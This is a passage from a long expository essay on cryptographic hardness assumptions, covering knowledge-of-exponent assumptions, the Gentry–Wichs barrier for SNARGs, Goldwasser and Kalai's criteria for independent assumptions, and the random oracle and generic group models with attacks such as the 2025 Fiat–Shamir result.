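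Another example comes from Phillip Rogaway. A fixed hash function that compresses its input must have collisions, which are pairs of inputs with the same output, so for each output length there is a small program that just prints a collision. The assumption that no such program exists is false, but users are safe as long as nobody knows the program. Canetti calls a reduction to the problem of finding such a program a reduction to human ignorance.

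Canetti would therefore state a security theorem as an unconditional recipe for turning an adversary that breaks X into one that breaks Y. The best recipes are complete algorithms. Others need outside advice, such as a value that depends on the adversary's program. A proof from KEA1 needs the exponent behind the adversary's output. That exponent depends on the game's public random values as well as the adversary's program, and the proof gives no way to compute it. Canetti concludes that knowledge-of-exponent claims are "holes" in a reduction that people fill with external advice.

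This view makes it easier to see that a user of such a theorem must believe someone could write the extractor the reduction needs for any working attack on the scheme. That is probably true for an attack that its author understands well, but the theorem also requires it for attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Calling the missing extractor a hole does not make that claim easier to test.

### How KEA2 was refuted

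An assumption without a referee can still be refuted. In 2004, Bellare and Palacio refuted KEA2, an assumption on which Satoshi Hada and Toshiaki Tanaka had based a zero-knowledge protocol with only three messages.

In KEA2 the adversary receives g, g^a, g^b and g^(ab), and must output C and Y such that Y = C^b. It can choose c and output either g^c and (g^b)^c, or (g^a)^c and (g^(ab))^c. KEA2 is the claim that these are the only ways, so some extractor can always find a c for which C equals either g^c or (g^a)^c.

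Hada and Tanaka had overlooked that an adversary can combine the two methods. The adversary in the refutation outputs C = g·g^a and Y = g^b·g^(ab). With base 2 modulo 23, a = 3 and b = 2, it sees 8, 4 and 18 and outputs C = 2·8 = 16 and Y = 4·18 = 3. The pair is valid because 16^2 = 3 modulo 23. This adversary does not seem to know a suitable c, but Bellare and Palacio still had to rule out every extractor. They did it with a reduction:

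1. Suppose that some extractor works against this adversary. Take a discrete logarithm problem, in which g and A = g^a are public and a is unknown.
2. Pick a random b and compute g^b and A^b, which equals g^(ab). Give the extractor all four values, which are exactly the inputs it expects.
3. The extractor returns c. If g^c = C, then g^c = g^(1+a), so a = c − 1.
4. If instead A^c = C, then ac = 1 + a modulo q, so a = 1/(c − 1).

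In the toy example, the extractor could return 4, because 2^4 = 16, or 5, because 8^5 = 16. Step 3 turns 4 into a = 3, and Step 4 turns 5 into 1/4, which is also 3 modulo 11, since 4·3 = 12 ≡ 1.

An extractor for this simple adversary would therefore solve discrete logarithms with probability close to one, so KEA2 is false if discrete logarithms are hard. The refutation has to be conditional because KEA2, like KEA1, would be true if discrete logarithms were easy.

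Bellare and Palacio proposed KEA3, a repaired version of KEA2 that allows for combinations by having the extractor return two exponents, c1 and c2, such that C = g^c1·(g^a)^c2. KEA3 implies KEA1, in which they found no weakness. The refutation of KEA2 invalidated Hada and Tanaka's proof but did not by itself show that anyone could cheat in their protocol. However, a separate small bug in the protocol did allow cheating. Bellare and Palacio fixed it and proved the patched protocol sound assuming KEA3 and the hardness of discrete logarithms.

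They were surprised that nobody had noticed the weakness before, since the attack needs only two multiplications. They also accepted the criticism that knowledge assumptions suppose a kind of reverse engineering of the adversary, and said their refutation had uncovered a different sort of problem.

### Extraction when the input is a scrambled program

The general definition of extractable hash functions by Bitansky and colleagues requires an extractor to work for every auxiliary input z. This is a problem because z could be a program. Suppose z is a scrambled program that takes h, computes a secret x from it, and outputs h(x). The adversary only has to run this program on h and copy the answer. The extractor gets the same scrambled program and must find an input that hashes to the same value. If the scrambling hides x well enough and h is hard to invert, the extractor will fail.

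The argument is immediate with perfect scrambling, but perfect scrambling is impossible for general programs. A more careful version needs only indistinguishability obfuscation. If that exists, no function that is hard to invert is extractable for every auxiliary input. Bitansky and colleagues had noted in 2011 that their construction needs extraction only for one specific distribution of auxiliary inputs, and the result does not rule out that narrower assumption.

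KEA2 and this general form of extraction failed in much the same way. Cryptographers showed that each knowledge assumption contradicts another claim they trust more, without anyone winning a game against a referee.

### Short proofs of long computations

Cryptographers tolerate knowledge assumptions mainly because they want SNARGs. A SNARG is a non-interactive argument that a statement is true, and it is far shorter than the ordinary proof. For example, a company that runs a long computation for a client could attach a SNARG to the result, and the client could then check the result with far less work than repeating the computation.

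The client or a trusted party publishes a reference string in advance. The prover holds a witness, which is an ordinary proof of the statement, such as a completed sudoku. The prover then sends one short message, and the verifier accepts or rejects it. In the traditional definition, the message's length is at most polylogarithmic in the lengths of the statement and the witness, so it grows no faster than a power of their logarithms.

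A SNARG is sound if no efficient prover can get a false statement accepted with more than negligible probability. Soundness cannot hold against provers with unlimited computing power, because otherwise even modest savings in proof length would make complexity classes collapse in ways theorists think unlikely. False statements have short proofs that the verifier would accept, and soundness means only that these proofs are too hard to find.

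A SNARG is adaptively sound if this holds even when the prover chooses the statement after seeing the reference string. The client needs this protection because a dishonest company could read the string before deciding which wrong result to claim. In the non-adaptive version, the prover must choose the statement before seeing the string.

Silvio Micali constructed a SNARG in the random oracle model, which idealises hash functions. Candidate constructions outside that model relied on knowledge assumptions. Gentry and Wichs proved that a large class of security proofs for SNARGs require assumptions of this sort.

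### The Gentry–Wichs theorem

The theorem is about black-box reductions, which use an attacker only through its inputs and outputs. If such a reduction proves from a falsifiable assumption that a SNARG for hard statements is adaptively sound, then that assumption is false.

"Hard statements" here are ones that meet two conditions. An efficient algorithm can generate true statements together with their witnesses, and some distribution of false statements, possibly inefficient to generate, cannot be told apart from the true ones by any subexponential-time algorithm. Pseudorandom generators are a natural source. If a generator stretches n random bits into 2n bits, the statements can have the form "this 2n-bit string is an output of the generator", with the seed as the witness. A truly random string almost never is an output, so it gives a false statement, but it is hard to tell apart from one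 that is.

Barhoush and colleagues divide the proof into four steps.

1. *False statements get proofs that look honest.* Pair random true statements with honest SNARG proofs. A result called the leakage lemma shows that some distribution pairs false statements with strings that efficient tests cannot distinguish from these. Suppose there were no such distribution. Then some test would give honest pairs a higher average score than any pairing of false statements with strings. One could take any statement, try every possible proof string, and keep the best score. True statements would score higher on average than false ones. For proofs of ℓ bits this search takes about 2^ℓ steps, and since ℓ is small, the hardness of the statements rules it out.

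2. *An inefficient attacker.* Let P be an algorithm that outputs these false statements with their strings. It may need exponential time. The SNARG's verifier must accept the strings, because running the verifier is itself an efficient test and the verifier accepts honest proofs. P therefore breaks the SNARG.

3. *An efficient imitation.* Let S be an algorithm that generates a true statement with its witness and proves it honestly. S runs quickly and attacks nothing, but by step 1 its outputs look just like P's. The reduction may ask for many pairs and still cannot tell whether it is talking to P or S.

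4. *The reduction breaks the assumption by itself.* A black-box reduction must work with every successful attacker, including one as slow as P. With access to P, it therefore wins the assumption's game against the referee. Now replace P with S. The reduction and the referee are both efficient, so if the reduction won noticeably less often, the two together would form an efficient test that distinguishes P from S. The reduction therefore still wins, and since S is efficient too, the combination is an efficient attack on the assumption.

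Suppose, for example, that a black-box reduction proved a SNARG adaptively sound if LWE is hard. Running that reduction with an honest prover in place of the attacker would solve LWE.

The proof uses falsifiability only in step 4, where the referee has to be efficient. A referee with unlimited computing power could recognise that S proves only true statements and refuse to let the reduction win. SNARG soundness has no efficient referee for hard statements, because the referee would have to decide whether the statement is false. If it had one, soundness would be a falsifiable assumption that trivially implies itself, which would contradict the theorem.

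### Where each condition matters

The theorem applies only when all its conditions hold, and cryptographers have found constructions that avoid it by dropping one or another. The table draws mainly on Lipmaa and Pavlyk's survey of what is possible.

| Condition given up | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| Short proofs | Non-interactive zero-knowledge proofs for all of NP, from falsifiable assumptions |
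| Hard statements | Adaptively sound short arguments for problems in P, from falsifiable assumptions |
| Falsifiable assumption | Adaptively sound SNARGs for NP, from knowledge assumptions |
| Adaptive soundness | Amit Sahai and Brent Waters's SNARG for NP, from obfuscation |
| Black-box reduction | Unknown: Lipmaa and Pavlyk leave general non-black-box reductions open |

Lipmaa and Pavlyk also presented their own non-adaptively sound SNARG, based on a new falsifiable assumption, and claimed it was the first. Later authors still credit only Sahai and Waters with a construction of this kind.

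Gentry and Wichs's proof also covers only assumptions that are supposed to hold even against non-uniform adversaries, which may contain a different stored hint for each input size. This is necessary because a reduction could query the attacker at very small sizes, where the reduction has enough time to tell true statements from false ones, so the imitation of the attacker has to contain stored answers. The theorem does not apply to assumptions that hold only against ordinary programs without hints, such as collision resistance for a single fixed hash function, the case that Canetti took from Rogaway.

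### The adaptively sound SNARGs of 2024

Several teams took another approach in 2024. Waters and David Wu constructed an adaptively sound SNARG for NP from indistinguishability obfuscation, one-way functions, and one-way functions whose outputs anyone can re-randomise, which they could build from factoring or discrete logarithms. Waters and Zhandry (2024), in *Adaptive Security in SNARGs via iO and Lossy Functions*, replaced the re-randomisable functions with a kind of lossy function that they built from LWE. These functions have a mode with only a small number of possible outputs, and that number does not depend on the length of the input. Waters and Wu then found a version that needs only obfuscation and one-way functions.

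All three constructions are consistent with the theorem because they assume subexponential hardness, meaning that the obfuscation and the one-way functions resist attackers who run for subexponential time, such as 2^(n^0.1) steps for keys of size n. The reduction can then run for that long too. If the keys are large enough compared with the statement, the reduction has time to decide whether the statement is true. It can therefore distinguish honest proofs of true statements from a real attack, and step 3 of the Gentry–Wichs argument fails. These constructions thus relax the theorem's condition that the reduction be efficient. The proof must not grow with the larger keys, so the constructions make the reference string grow instead.

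Surya Mathialagan, Spencer Peters and Vinod Vaikuntanathan showed that Sahai and Waters's original SNARG is already adaptively sound if the verifier holds a secret key. Gentry and Wichs's theorem also covers verifiers with secret keys, and they too get past this barrier by assuming subexponential hardness. They also built a SNARG for UP, the part of NP in which each true statement has exactly one witness, from an assumption called evasive LWE, which is not falsifiable. As Barhoush, Morimae and Movassagh explain, evasive LWE has no efficient referee because its statement ranges over all ways of sampling auxiliary input.

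### A barrier for the non-adaptive case

Chen and Jin (2026) found barriers even for non-adaptive soundness, which the theorem does not cover and which had seemed an easier way around it. Their results, in *On the Impossibility of SNARGs with Short CRS*, first presented at the FOCS conference in 2025, concern SNARGs for NP whose reference string is much shorter than the witness.

Their broader result rules out black-box reductions from falsifiable assumptions when the reductions run in polynomial time, fix all their queries to the attacker in advance, and make a number of queries that does not grow with the statement. The result assumes a strong kind of pseudorandom generator. Chen and Jin observe that every known SNARG proved from the polynomial hardness of standard assumptions has a reduction that queries its attacker just once, which meets both conditions on queries. A SNARG with a short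 reference string based on such assumptions will therefore need a different kind of security proof.

They also rule out all uniform polynomial-time black-box reductions from falsifiable assumptions for updatable SNARGs, if LWE is subexponentially hard. In an updatable SNARG, a prover can extend an existing proof as a computation continues.

### Quantum reductions

Gorjan Alagic, Dana Dachman-Soled and colleagues extended the Gentry–Wichs theorem to reductions that run on a quantum computer and query the attacker on a superposition of inputs.

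Barhoush and colleagues applied the method to a different problem, in which a classical computer checks the claims of a quantum one. They consider statements in QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP, where the witness is a quantum state. Urmila Mahadev found a four-message protocol for this that relies on LWE. Barhoush and colleagues asked whether the prover could instead send a single message after a set-up that does not depend on the statement. The leakage lemma does not apply directly, because the proofs may be long and trying them all would take exponential time. They therefore give the distinguisher an oracle that can find classical proofs, and assume that some true and false QMA statements remain indistinguishable even with this oracle, since their witnesses are quantum. Under that assumption, no quantum black-box reduction can base a one-message scheme on a falsifiable assumption.

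The result does not extend to BQP, the class of problems that a quantum computer can solve efficiently by itself. A quantum referee can decide whether a BQP statement is true, so the soundness of a one-message scheme for BQP is a falsifiable assumption.

In August 2026, Barhoush, Morimae and Movassagh proved a similar theorem for witness encryption with QMA statements, and hence for obfuscation of quantum programs when the obfuscated program is an ordinary bit string. The security game for witness encryption is harder to handle because the adversary first chooses a statement and then attacks a ciphertext. They ruled out only reductions that query the attacker classically, fix all queries in advance, and use a single key size and honestly generated ciphertexts. But their proof needs no stored hints, so it also covers assumptions that hold only against uniform adversaries.

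### The case from use

People began using zk-SNARKs before these questions were settled. These are SNARGs that also hide the witness and guarantee that the prover knows one. Lipmaa and Pavlyk describe them as the most popular argument systems for NP. The digital currency Zcash uses them, and non-succinct alternatives are too inefficient for such applications.

Defenders of knowledge assumptions can also argue that anyone who wants both SNARKs and ordinary collision-resistant hash functions is committed to a similar assumption. Bitansky and colleagues proved that if both exist, then so do hash functions that are extractable in a slightly weaker sense.

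Deployment also gives attackers a motive. Someone who could prove false statements to a digital currency might be able to create money, which is a better reward than RSA Security offered for factoring its challenge numbers. But a thief would have good reason to keep the method secret. The absence of known thefts also supports the SNARKs more directly than the assumptions in their proofs, because an adversary that produces a valid pair (C, Y) and has no extractor would refute KEA1 without forging a proof.

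## Assumptions tied to one scheme or to a restricted attacker

The game-based definition of falsifiability excludes knowledge assumptions but admits Alice's assumption that nobody can forge her signatures. Goldwasser and Kalai (2015), in *Cryptographic Assumptions*, argued that the definition therefore admits too much. They wanted assumptions to be both falsifiable and independent of the constructions that rely on them.

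### Independence and the win-win test

A proof is only as good as its assumption. Goldwasser and Kalai responded to a sharp increase in new assumptions, many of which were complex to define and some of which were hard to separate from the schemes that used them. They concluded that the field needed a way to classify assumptions, governed by the principle that an assumption should be independent of the construction that uses it.

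An assumption's independence from the scheme is harder to check than its falsifiability, because a designer can restate the scheme's security as a problem about groups or polynomials without mentioning the scheme. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, complain that some published assumptions only thinly disguise the adversary's task.

One way to recognize an assumption that merely restates a scheme's security is to ask what people would learn if it were false. A fast algorithm for factoring large numbers would break RSA, but it would also be a major discovery in number theory. With a reduction to factoring, therefore, either the scheme is secure or an attack on it teaches something of interest in its own right. A forgery of Alice's signatures would show only that Alice had designed a bad scheme. Goldwasser and Kalai feared that provable security would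 lose its meaning if cryptographers stopped caring about this difference.

The test also matters in practice, because people are more likely to attack a problem that interests them for its own sake. Koblitz and Menezes note that when a problem matters only to one proof, the reduction usually runs in one direction, so solving the problem invalidates the proof but may leave the scheme unbroken. The scheme's promoters can then publish a new proof from a slightly different assumption, and the solver's work no longer matters to anyone. Koblitz and Menezes therefore prefer problems that are equivalent to breaking the scheme.

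Alice's assumption has exactly that equivalence, so equivalence cannot replace independence. A few schemes have both. Michael Rabin's variant of RSA, for example, uses squaring modulo N instead of a higher power, and anyone who can undo the squaring can factor N.

### What counts as a complexity assumption

Goldwasser and Kalai prefer complexity assumptions, which come in two kinds. Two efficient algorithms, D and R, define a *search* assumption. D draws a random instance x, and R decides whether a proposed answer y is correct for x. The assumption is that every efficient algorithm M has a negligible probability of producing an answer M(x) that R accepts. For factoring, D multiplies two random primes and R checks the factors.

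In a *privately verifiable* search assumption, R may also use the random choices that D made. The computational Diffie–Hellman problem needs this because, for general groups, no efficient way is known to check an answer from the two public values alone. In the earlier example, the adversary is given 8 and 9 and must answer 16, which R can check easily given the exponents 3 and 5.

A *decision* assumption consists of two efficient samplers, D₀ and D₁, and holds if no efficient algorithm can tell their outputs apart with more than negligible advantage.

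In both kinds, the adversary receives one input and gives one answer. This excludes Alice's assumption, because her forger may ask for signatures before answering. It also excludes the usual definition of a secure block cipher, and therefore the standard claim about AES, which Naor's two better classes also left out.

A ban on queries still does not guarantee independence. Goldwasser and Kalai's example is a delegation scheme, in which a client hands a long computation to a company and receives the result with a short proof. Suppose that the client publishes a first message x, and the company replies with a claim and a proof. The claim that this scheme is sound fits the definition of a search assumption:

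1. D generates the client's message x.
2. The adversary answers with y, which contains a claim such as "program P outputs 1 on input u" and a proof of it.
3. R runs P on u and accepts y if the claim is false but the client would have believed the proof.

R can rerun P because P runs in polynomial time. Rerunning P would defeat the purpose of delegation, but R only serves to define the assumption and never has to be run in practice. The soundness of a particular delegation scheme therefore counts as a complexity assumption, which is absurd if the class is meant to exclude such assumptions.

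Goldwasser and Kalai define a *t-search* assumption as a search assumption in which almost every instance has at most t correct answers. Factoring is a 1-search assumption because a modulus has one pair of prime factors, and a discrete logarithm problem likewise has one exponent in the allowed range. The soundness of the delegation scheme, by contrast, can have exponentially many answers, because the cheating company can choose any of exponentially many inputs u and make a false claim about it. Requiring a small t makes it harder to pass off a scheme's security as an assumption, because there are usually many ways to cheat.

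### Why many answers can be safer

A large t is only a warning sign, as Goldwasser and Kalai showed with two lattice problems. The first, LWE, is to recover a secret from equations with small errors, and with suitable parameters it has one correct answer. The second, the short integer solution problem (SIS), is to find a combination of given vectors that adds up to zero modulo q, using small integer coefficients that are not all zero. SIS usually has exponentially many correct answers, so LWE looks better if we compare only the number of answers.

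But anyone who can solve SIS can also recognise LWE equations. The earlier example, modulo 17, had these three:

- 2x + 7y ≈ 8
- 4x + y ≈ 16
- 5x + 9y ≈ 9

If the left-hand sides are the vectors (2, 7), (4, 1) and (5, 9), a SIS solver could find the coefficients 1, 0 and 3, since (2, 7) + 3·(5, 9) = (17, 34), which is zero modulo 17. The same combination of the right-hand sides is 8 + 3·9 = 35, which is 1 modulo 17. The secret has cancelled out, so this 1 comes only from the errors. If the right-hand sides were random, all 17 remainders would be equally likely. With realistic parameters and repeated trials, consistently small results distinguish LWE equations from random ones.

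If the decision version of LWE is hard, then SIS is also hard for matching parameters. No classical reduction in the other direction is known, so SIS could be hard even if LWE turned out to be easy. SIS is therefore the safer assumption, even though it has exponentially many answers. Someone who rejected every assumption with a large t would reject SIS and keep LWE, even though the hardness of LWE implies the hardness of SIS.

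### Concrete and generic assumptions

Factoring and LWE are concrete assumptions because each names a particular problem. A generic assumption claims only that some object exists, such as a one-way function. It is more likely to be true, since any one of many candidates could satisfy it. Barak lists candidates including block ciphers, hash functions and several combinatorial puzzles, such as finding a large group of mutually connected points planted in a random network. He remarks that almost any jumble of simple operations without special structure seems to give a one-way function.

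However, the assumption that a one-way function exists doesn't name one that people could use or publish a challenge for. Leonid Levin solved this in theory by describing a *universal* one-way function, a specific function that is one-way if any one-way function exists. In one version, the function reads the start of its input as a program, runs that program on the rest for a limited number of steps, and outputs the program with its result. If a one-way function exists, some program of fixed length computes one within the limit, after suitable padding. A random input begins with that program with a small but fixed probability, so anyone who can invert the universal function on nearly all inputs can also invert the one-way function that the program computes. A standard construction then turns a function that is hard to invert on a small fraction of inputs into one that is hard to invert on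 almost all of them.

This turns the generic assumption into a concrete one, but it has no practical use. If the right program is 1,000 bits long, only about one random input in 2^1000 begins with it.

An obfuscator is secure if the scrambled versions of any two equivalent programs of the same size look alike. For each pair of programs, this is a decision assumption in which D₀ scrambles one program and D₁ the other. But the number of pairs grows exponentially with the programs' size, so assuming that even one particular obfuscator is secure means making exponentially many assumptions. Cryptanalysts could study some pairs for years without learning much about the rest. A reduction from all the pairs to one well-studied problem would remove this difficulty.

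### Attackers who may only query the hash

Designers can also make a proof easier by restricting the attacker. In the random oracle model, everyone can learn a hash value only by querying an oracle, whereas a real attacker has the hash function's code and can study it. Koblitz and Menezes report Daniel Bernstein's suggestion that such a model is best understood as a stipulation that attacks will not exploit any feature of the hash function.

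Bellare and Rogaway's inverter for hashed RSA signatures makes up the hash values itself, so it can plant its target among them. It cannot do this when the hash function is fixed, because the forger then computes the values alone. A forgery that exploited the hash function would therefore not show how to solve the RSA problem. Canetti concluded more generally in 1998, using the Diffie–Hellman problem as his example, that an attack on the real scheme need not refute the assumption in the proof. The security of each scheme again becomes a separate problem, which is the dependence on one construction that Goldwasser and Kalai wanted to avoid.

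In *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*, Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi (1998) showed that some signature and encryption schemes are secure with a random oracle but insecure when any real hash function replaces it. Their signature scheme takes three steps to build.

1. Let f be a family of hash functions, in which a public seed s selects the function f_s. Take a secure signature scheme and add a strange rule. Before signing a message m, the signer reads m as a seed, computes f_m(m), and compares it with the oracle's answer on m. If they match, the signer publishes the secret key. With a random oracle, a match almost never happens. But if the designer replaces the oracle with f_s, an attacker can ask for a signature on the message s, and the two values always match.

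2. This scheme fails only with the family f. To make one that fails with every family, let the message also contain a program for computing the hash family. The signer runs whatever program the message contains. Unfortunately no single polynomial bounds the running time of all efficient programs, so the signer may need slightly more than polynomial time.

3. To save the signer this work, the attacker runs the program and attaches a short proof of the result, of the kind that Micali constructed in the random oracle model. The signer only has to check the proof.

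Canetti and colleagues called their schemes "unnatural" and did not claim that any published scheme had the same problem. But they could alter practically any scheme in the same way without making it less secure in the model. Bellare, Boldyreva and Palacio (2004) gave another example and called such schemes *uninstantiable*.

Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi could not agree on what followed, so they published separate conclusions. Canetti called the random oracle model a bad abstraction. Goldreich thought it could serve as a sanity check, because a scheme that fails even against restricted attackers is certainly bad, but he did not count passing the check as evidence of security. Halevi preferred that standards use schemes with proofs in the model over schemes without them. He was uneasy that theory could not explain why these schemes seemed to work so well. He considered that their success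 might be "a mirage" and that attacks would come later, though he thought this would become less likely as time passed without any.

For a long time, defenders of the model did not have to take any of its failures seriously. Koblitz and Menezes wrote that researchers had produced only contrived failures, which violated obvious cryptographic principles. A scheme whose signer publishes the secret key under some condition certainly fits that description.

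Koblitz and Menezes also argued that avoiding random oracles can do harm. Rosario Gennaro, Halevi and Tal Rabin designed an RSA-type signature whose proof does not need them. Bob's public key contains a modulus n and a number t, and a signature s on a message with hash value h is valid if s^h leaves remainder t modulo n. With n = 143, t = 42 and h = 7, the signature is 3. An impostor can choose a different modulus, say 221, compute 3^7 = 2187 = 9·221 + 198, and publish 221 and 198 as his own key. Bob's signature is then valid under the impostor's key. Koblitz and Menezes point out that ordinary RSA signatures with a fixed exponent do not allow this attack. The standard definition of a secure signature does not rule it out, so the proof is correct but does not protect Bob if, for example, the impostor uses the signature to claim Bob's lottery ticket.

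### The Fiat–Shamir attack of 2025

In January 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov made it harder to dismiss the counterexamples as artificial. They attacked proofs made with the Fiat–Shamir transform, a very common use of hash functions in cryptography. In an interactive proof, a verifier asks the prover random questions. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir replaced each question with a hash of the messages so far, so the prover can produce the whole proof alone. This is safe in the random oracle model, because the prover cannot predict a question before fixing the messages that determine it.

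The attack concerns a proof system for long computations based on a protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Guy Rothblum. Its verifier tests claims about the values in the computation at random points instead of reading every value. In a toy version, the prover claims that a computation outputs the pair (0, 0), and the verifier picks a random r modulo 23 and checks that (1 − r)·u + r·v is zero, where (u, v) is the real output. If the real output is (5, 4), the sum is 5 − r, so the false claim passes only when r = 5. With a modulus of realistic size, the chance of picking such an r is negligible.

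But under Fiat–Shamir, r is a hash value. A computation can include the hash function, so it can calculate r from its own inputs and output the pair (r, r − 1). This pair is never (0, 0), yet (1 − r)·r + r·(r − 1) is always zero, so the false claim passes every time. This is impossible with a random oracle because no program can contain one.

For any hash function, Khovratovich and his co-authors could build a computation about which the system accepts a proof of a false claim. They also showed that for any program and any chosen output, there is another program that behaves identically but lets a cheating prover convince the system of that output, even if it is wrong. Testing what a program does would therefore not reveal the problem, and someone would have to inspect how it was written.

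Canetti and colleagues had deliberately built a flaw into their signature scheme, but the proof system here was a standard one that people already studied and used. *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) presents the result as a case where ideal models can make people confident in schemes that are insecure in reality. The computation is still artificial, since nobody would ordinarily write a program to predict the verifier's questions about itself. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the situation "still highly contrived" and expected no practical attacks from it, though he thought the result was exciting as theory.

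The risk from this attack depends on who chooses the program. A company that proves facts about its own fixed, public program faces little risk. A service that accepts programs from strangers and pays out based on their proofs faces more, because a thief could write a contrived program. The attack does not apply to hashed RSA signatures, since the signer never runs a program that the attacker supplies. So the apparent security of one important kind of scheme did turn out to be Halevi's mirage, while the other schemes lost only the general argument that no natural scheme had ever failed.

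### Attackers who ignore the group's structure

The generic group model restricts attackers in another way. It gives each group element a random label, and the attacker can only ask an oracle to combine labelled elements. A real attacker working with the powers of 2 modulo 23, by contrast, sees numbers such as 8 and 9 and can use any fact about them. Victor Shoup proved, without any unproved assumption, that finding a discrete logarithm in this model takes on the order of √q steps when the group has prime order q. For the elliptic curve groups in common use, q is around 2^256, so the bound is about 2^128 steps.

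The proof does not cover attacks that use more than labels, and such attacks exist. The best known algorithms for numbers modulo a large prime take subexponential time because they exploit the group elements being ordinary integers, many of which are products of small primes. No comparable method is known for well-chosen elliptic curves. Koblitz and Menezes say that confidence in those curves comes from three decades of work on concrete attacks, not from the generic model. They consider the model riskier than random oracles because every group used in cryptography has some visible structure to exploit, while a good hash function has none.

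Their main example is Bluetooth. Two devices agree on a key by exchanging points on an elliptic curve, each with coordinates x and y. Both screens then show a six-digit code, and the owner confirms that the codes match. Yehuda Lindell published a security proof for this procedure in 2009. In 2018, Eli Biham and Lior Neumann broke it on all Bluetooth implementations. An attacker between the devices replaced both y-coordinates with 0. The codes still matched because the devices computed them only from the x-coordinates. A quarter of the time, both devices ended up with a key of zero.

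Lindell's proof treated each point as a single abstract group element and included the whole element in the code, so in that version of the protocol the owner would almost certainly have seen two different codes. Strictly speaking, the failure came from a mismatch between the protocol in the proof and the one in the devices, and nobody refuted a hardness assumption. But the mismatch is easy to miss in a model where points have no coordinates.

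Designers also sometimes use generic proofs to support assumptions they introduced to avoid random oracles. Koblitz and Menezes doubt that this is progress, because it only replaces one restricted attacker with a less realistic one.

### Goldreich's map and the "bizarre" problems

In *On Cryptographic Assumptions*, an essay for a panel in December 2013, Goldreich asked theorists to state the assumption behind every result, as complexity theorists do when a theorem depends on P ≠ NP. He did not divide assumptions into acceptable and unacceptable ones. He described cryptographers as drawing a map whose arrows show which assumptions and tools imply which others. He thought that saying obfuscation implies some tool could be more informative than saying the tool follows from whichever assumption currently gives obfuscation.

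The map is useful because it stays correct when an assumption turns out to be false. If somebody breaks a candidate obfuscator, the theorem that obfuscation implies the tool is still true. But the map doesn't show which assumptions to believe, and it would include an arrow from Alice's assumption to the security of her scheme like any other. Goldwasser and Kalai's classification is an attempt to judge which assumptions are acceptable.

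Goldreich also applied his rule to ideal models. He preferred to call a scheme "not insecure" rather than "secure" in a model. He made an allowance for practitioners, who have to build something that works now and for whom a random oracle proof may be the best assurance available. A practical assumption also needs details that theory leaves out, such as key sizes and the cost of computing power.

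Koblitz and Menezes criticized the growing number of assumptions in *The brave new world of bodacious assumptions in cryptography* (2010). They wrote that newcomers would expect security proofs to use a few natural, well-studied problems but would find a "menagerie of ornate and bizarre mathematical problems". *Breaking provably secure systems* (2010), a blog post about the article, concluded that provably secure systems can be broken and have been.

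The best-known angry replies were to earlier articles. Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, wrote that it felt ridiculous to have to answer Koblitz and Menezes's claim that the theorem-proof style of mathematics is often of limited relevance to cryptography. Koblitz (2007), in *The uneasy relationship between mathematics and cryptography*, provoked enough hostile letters that he later posted excerpts on a web page. *The Swift-Boating of Modern Cryptography* was another reply to that article. These disputes were about whether proofs deserve their prestige, not whether the assumptions are too exotic. Koblitz and Menezes accept that proofs impose precision and rule out whole categories of attack. To support their criticism of exotic assumptions, they quote Goldwasser and Kalai, two leading defenders of provable security.

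### When RSA was new

A defender of new assumptions can reply that the respected ones were once new too. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published their key exchange in 1976, and the RSA system became widely known in August 1977. At first, the computational Diffie–Hellman assumption was little more than the claim that an eavesdropper could not find the key in their scheme. The RSA assumption was that nobody could invert the RSA function, which was the scheme itself. Neither assumption was much more independent of its scheme than Alice's. They became independent over time, as other people built different schemes on them and attacked them for reasons of their own.

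An assumption thus gains some of its independence through use, and a rule that required independence from the start might have excluded RSA. But even in 1977, RSA had one advantage over Alice's scheme, which was that the obvious way to attack it was factoring, a problem mathematicians had studied for centuries. A break through factoring would therefore have passed the win-win test at once.

Barak imagines an alternative history in which a mathematician named Dieter Chor finds a fast algorithm for factoring and discrete logarithms in December 1977. He suspects that scientists would have concluded that public-key cryptography was impossible and distrusted every later proposal. He thinks our own world may not be so different, since there is still no strong evidence that either problem is hard.

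The success of RSA is also a biased example, because people remember the assumptions that survived. In 1978, the year the RSA paper appeared in a journal, Ralph Merkle and Hellman published a public-key scheme based on the knapsack problem, the problem of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total. Their assumption was as new as the RSA assumption, and Shamir broke the basic scheme within a few years.

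## Interactive and made-to-measure assumptions, and how they have fared

Designers kept inventing assumptions after Merkle and Hellman's knapsack scheme failed, because the older assumptions did not give them everything they wanted. Their goals included signatures shorter than RSA's, signatures on messages the signer cannot see, and obfuscated programs. For each of these, someone proposed an assumption designed to make the security proof work.

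### Assumptions that grow with use

*Short Signatures Without Random Oracles and the SDH Assumption in Bilinear Groups* (Boneh and Boyen, 2007) describes a signature scheme with a proof that avoids random oracles. Its signatures are as short as those of DSA, a long-standing US standard, and the basic version needs only one group element per signature, the minimum. To achieve this, the scheme relies on a non-standard assumption, as *Optimal generic attack against basic Boneh-Boyen signatures* (Fu, Chang and Jao, 2022) points out.

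Let g generate a group of prime order p. The signer keeps x secret, publishes g^x, and signs a number m with σ = g^(1/(x+m)), with division modulo p. In the toy group of powers of 2 modulo 23, which has order 11, a signer with x = 7 signs m = 2 with σ = 9, because 9^(7+2) = 2 modulo 23. Users who don't know x can check the signature with a pairing, a function on certain elliptic curves that can multiply two hidden exponents, but only once.

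The *q-strong Diffie–Hellman* (q-SDH) problem is to find any number c together with g^(1/(x+c)), given g, g^x, g^(x²) and so on up to g^(x^q). Cryptographers call such assumptions q-type, because the adversary receives more related values as q grows. The proof for the basic scheme shows why the extra powers are there. It covers a forger who must name the messages it wants signed in advance:

1. The forger names q − 1 messages. The reduction forms the polynomial f(x) = (x + m₁)(x + m₂)…, with one factor per message, and computes h = g^f(x) from the powers it was given, without knowing x. It uses h in place of g as the scheme's base.
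2. The signature on m₁ is h^(1/(x+m₁)). The division cancels one factor of f and leaves a polynomial, so the reduction can compute this signature from the powers as well.
3. The forger signs a new message m. Here x + m does not divide f(x), so the division leaves a remainder, and from the remainder the reduction extracts g^(1/(x+m)), which solves the q-SDH problem.

The reduction therefore needs roughly one power for each signature the forger sees, so a signer who issues a million signatures relies on a stronger assumption than a signer who issues ten.

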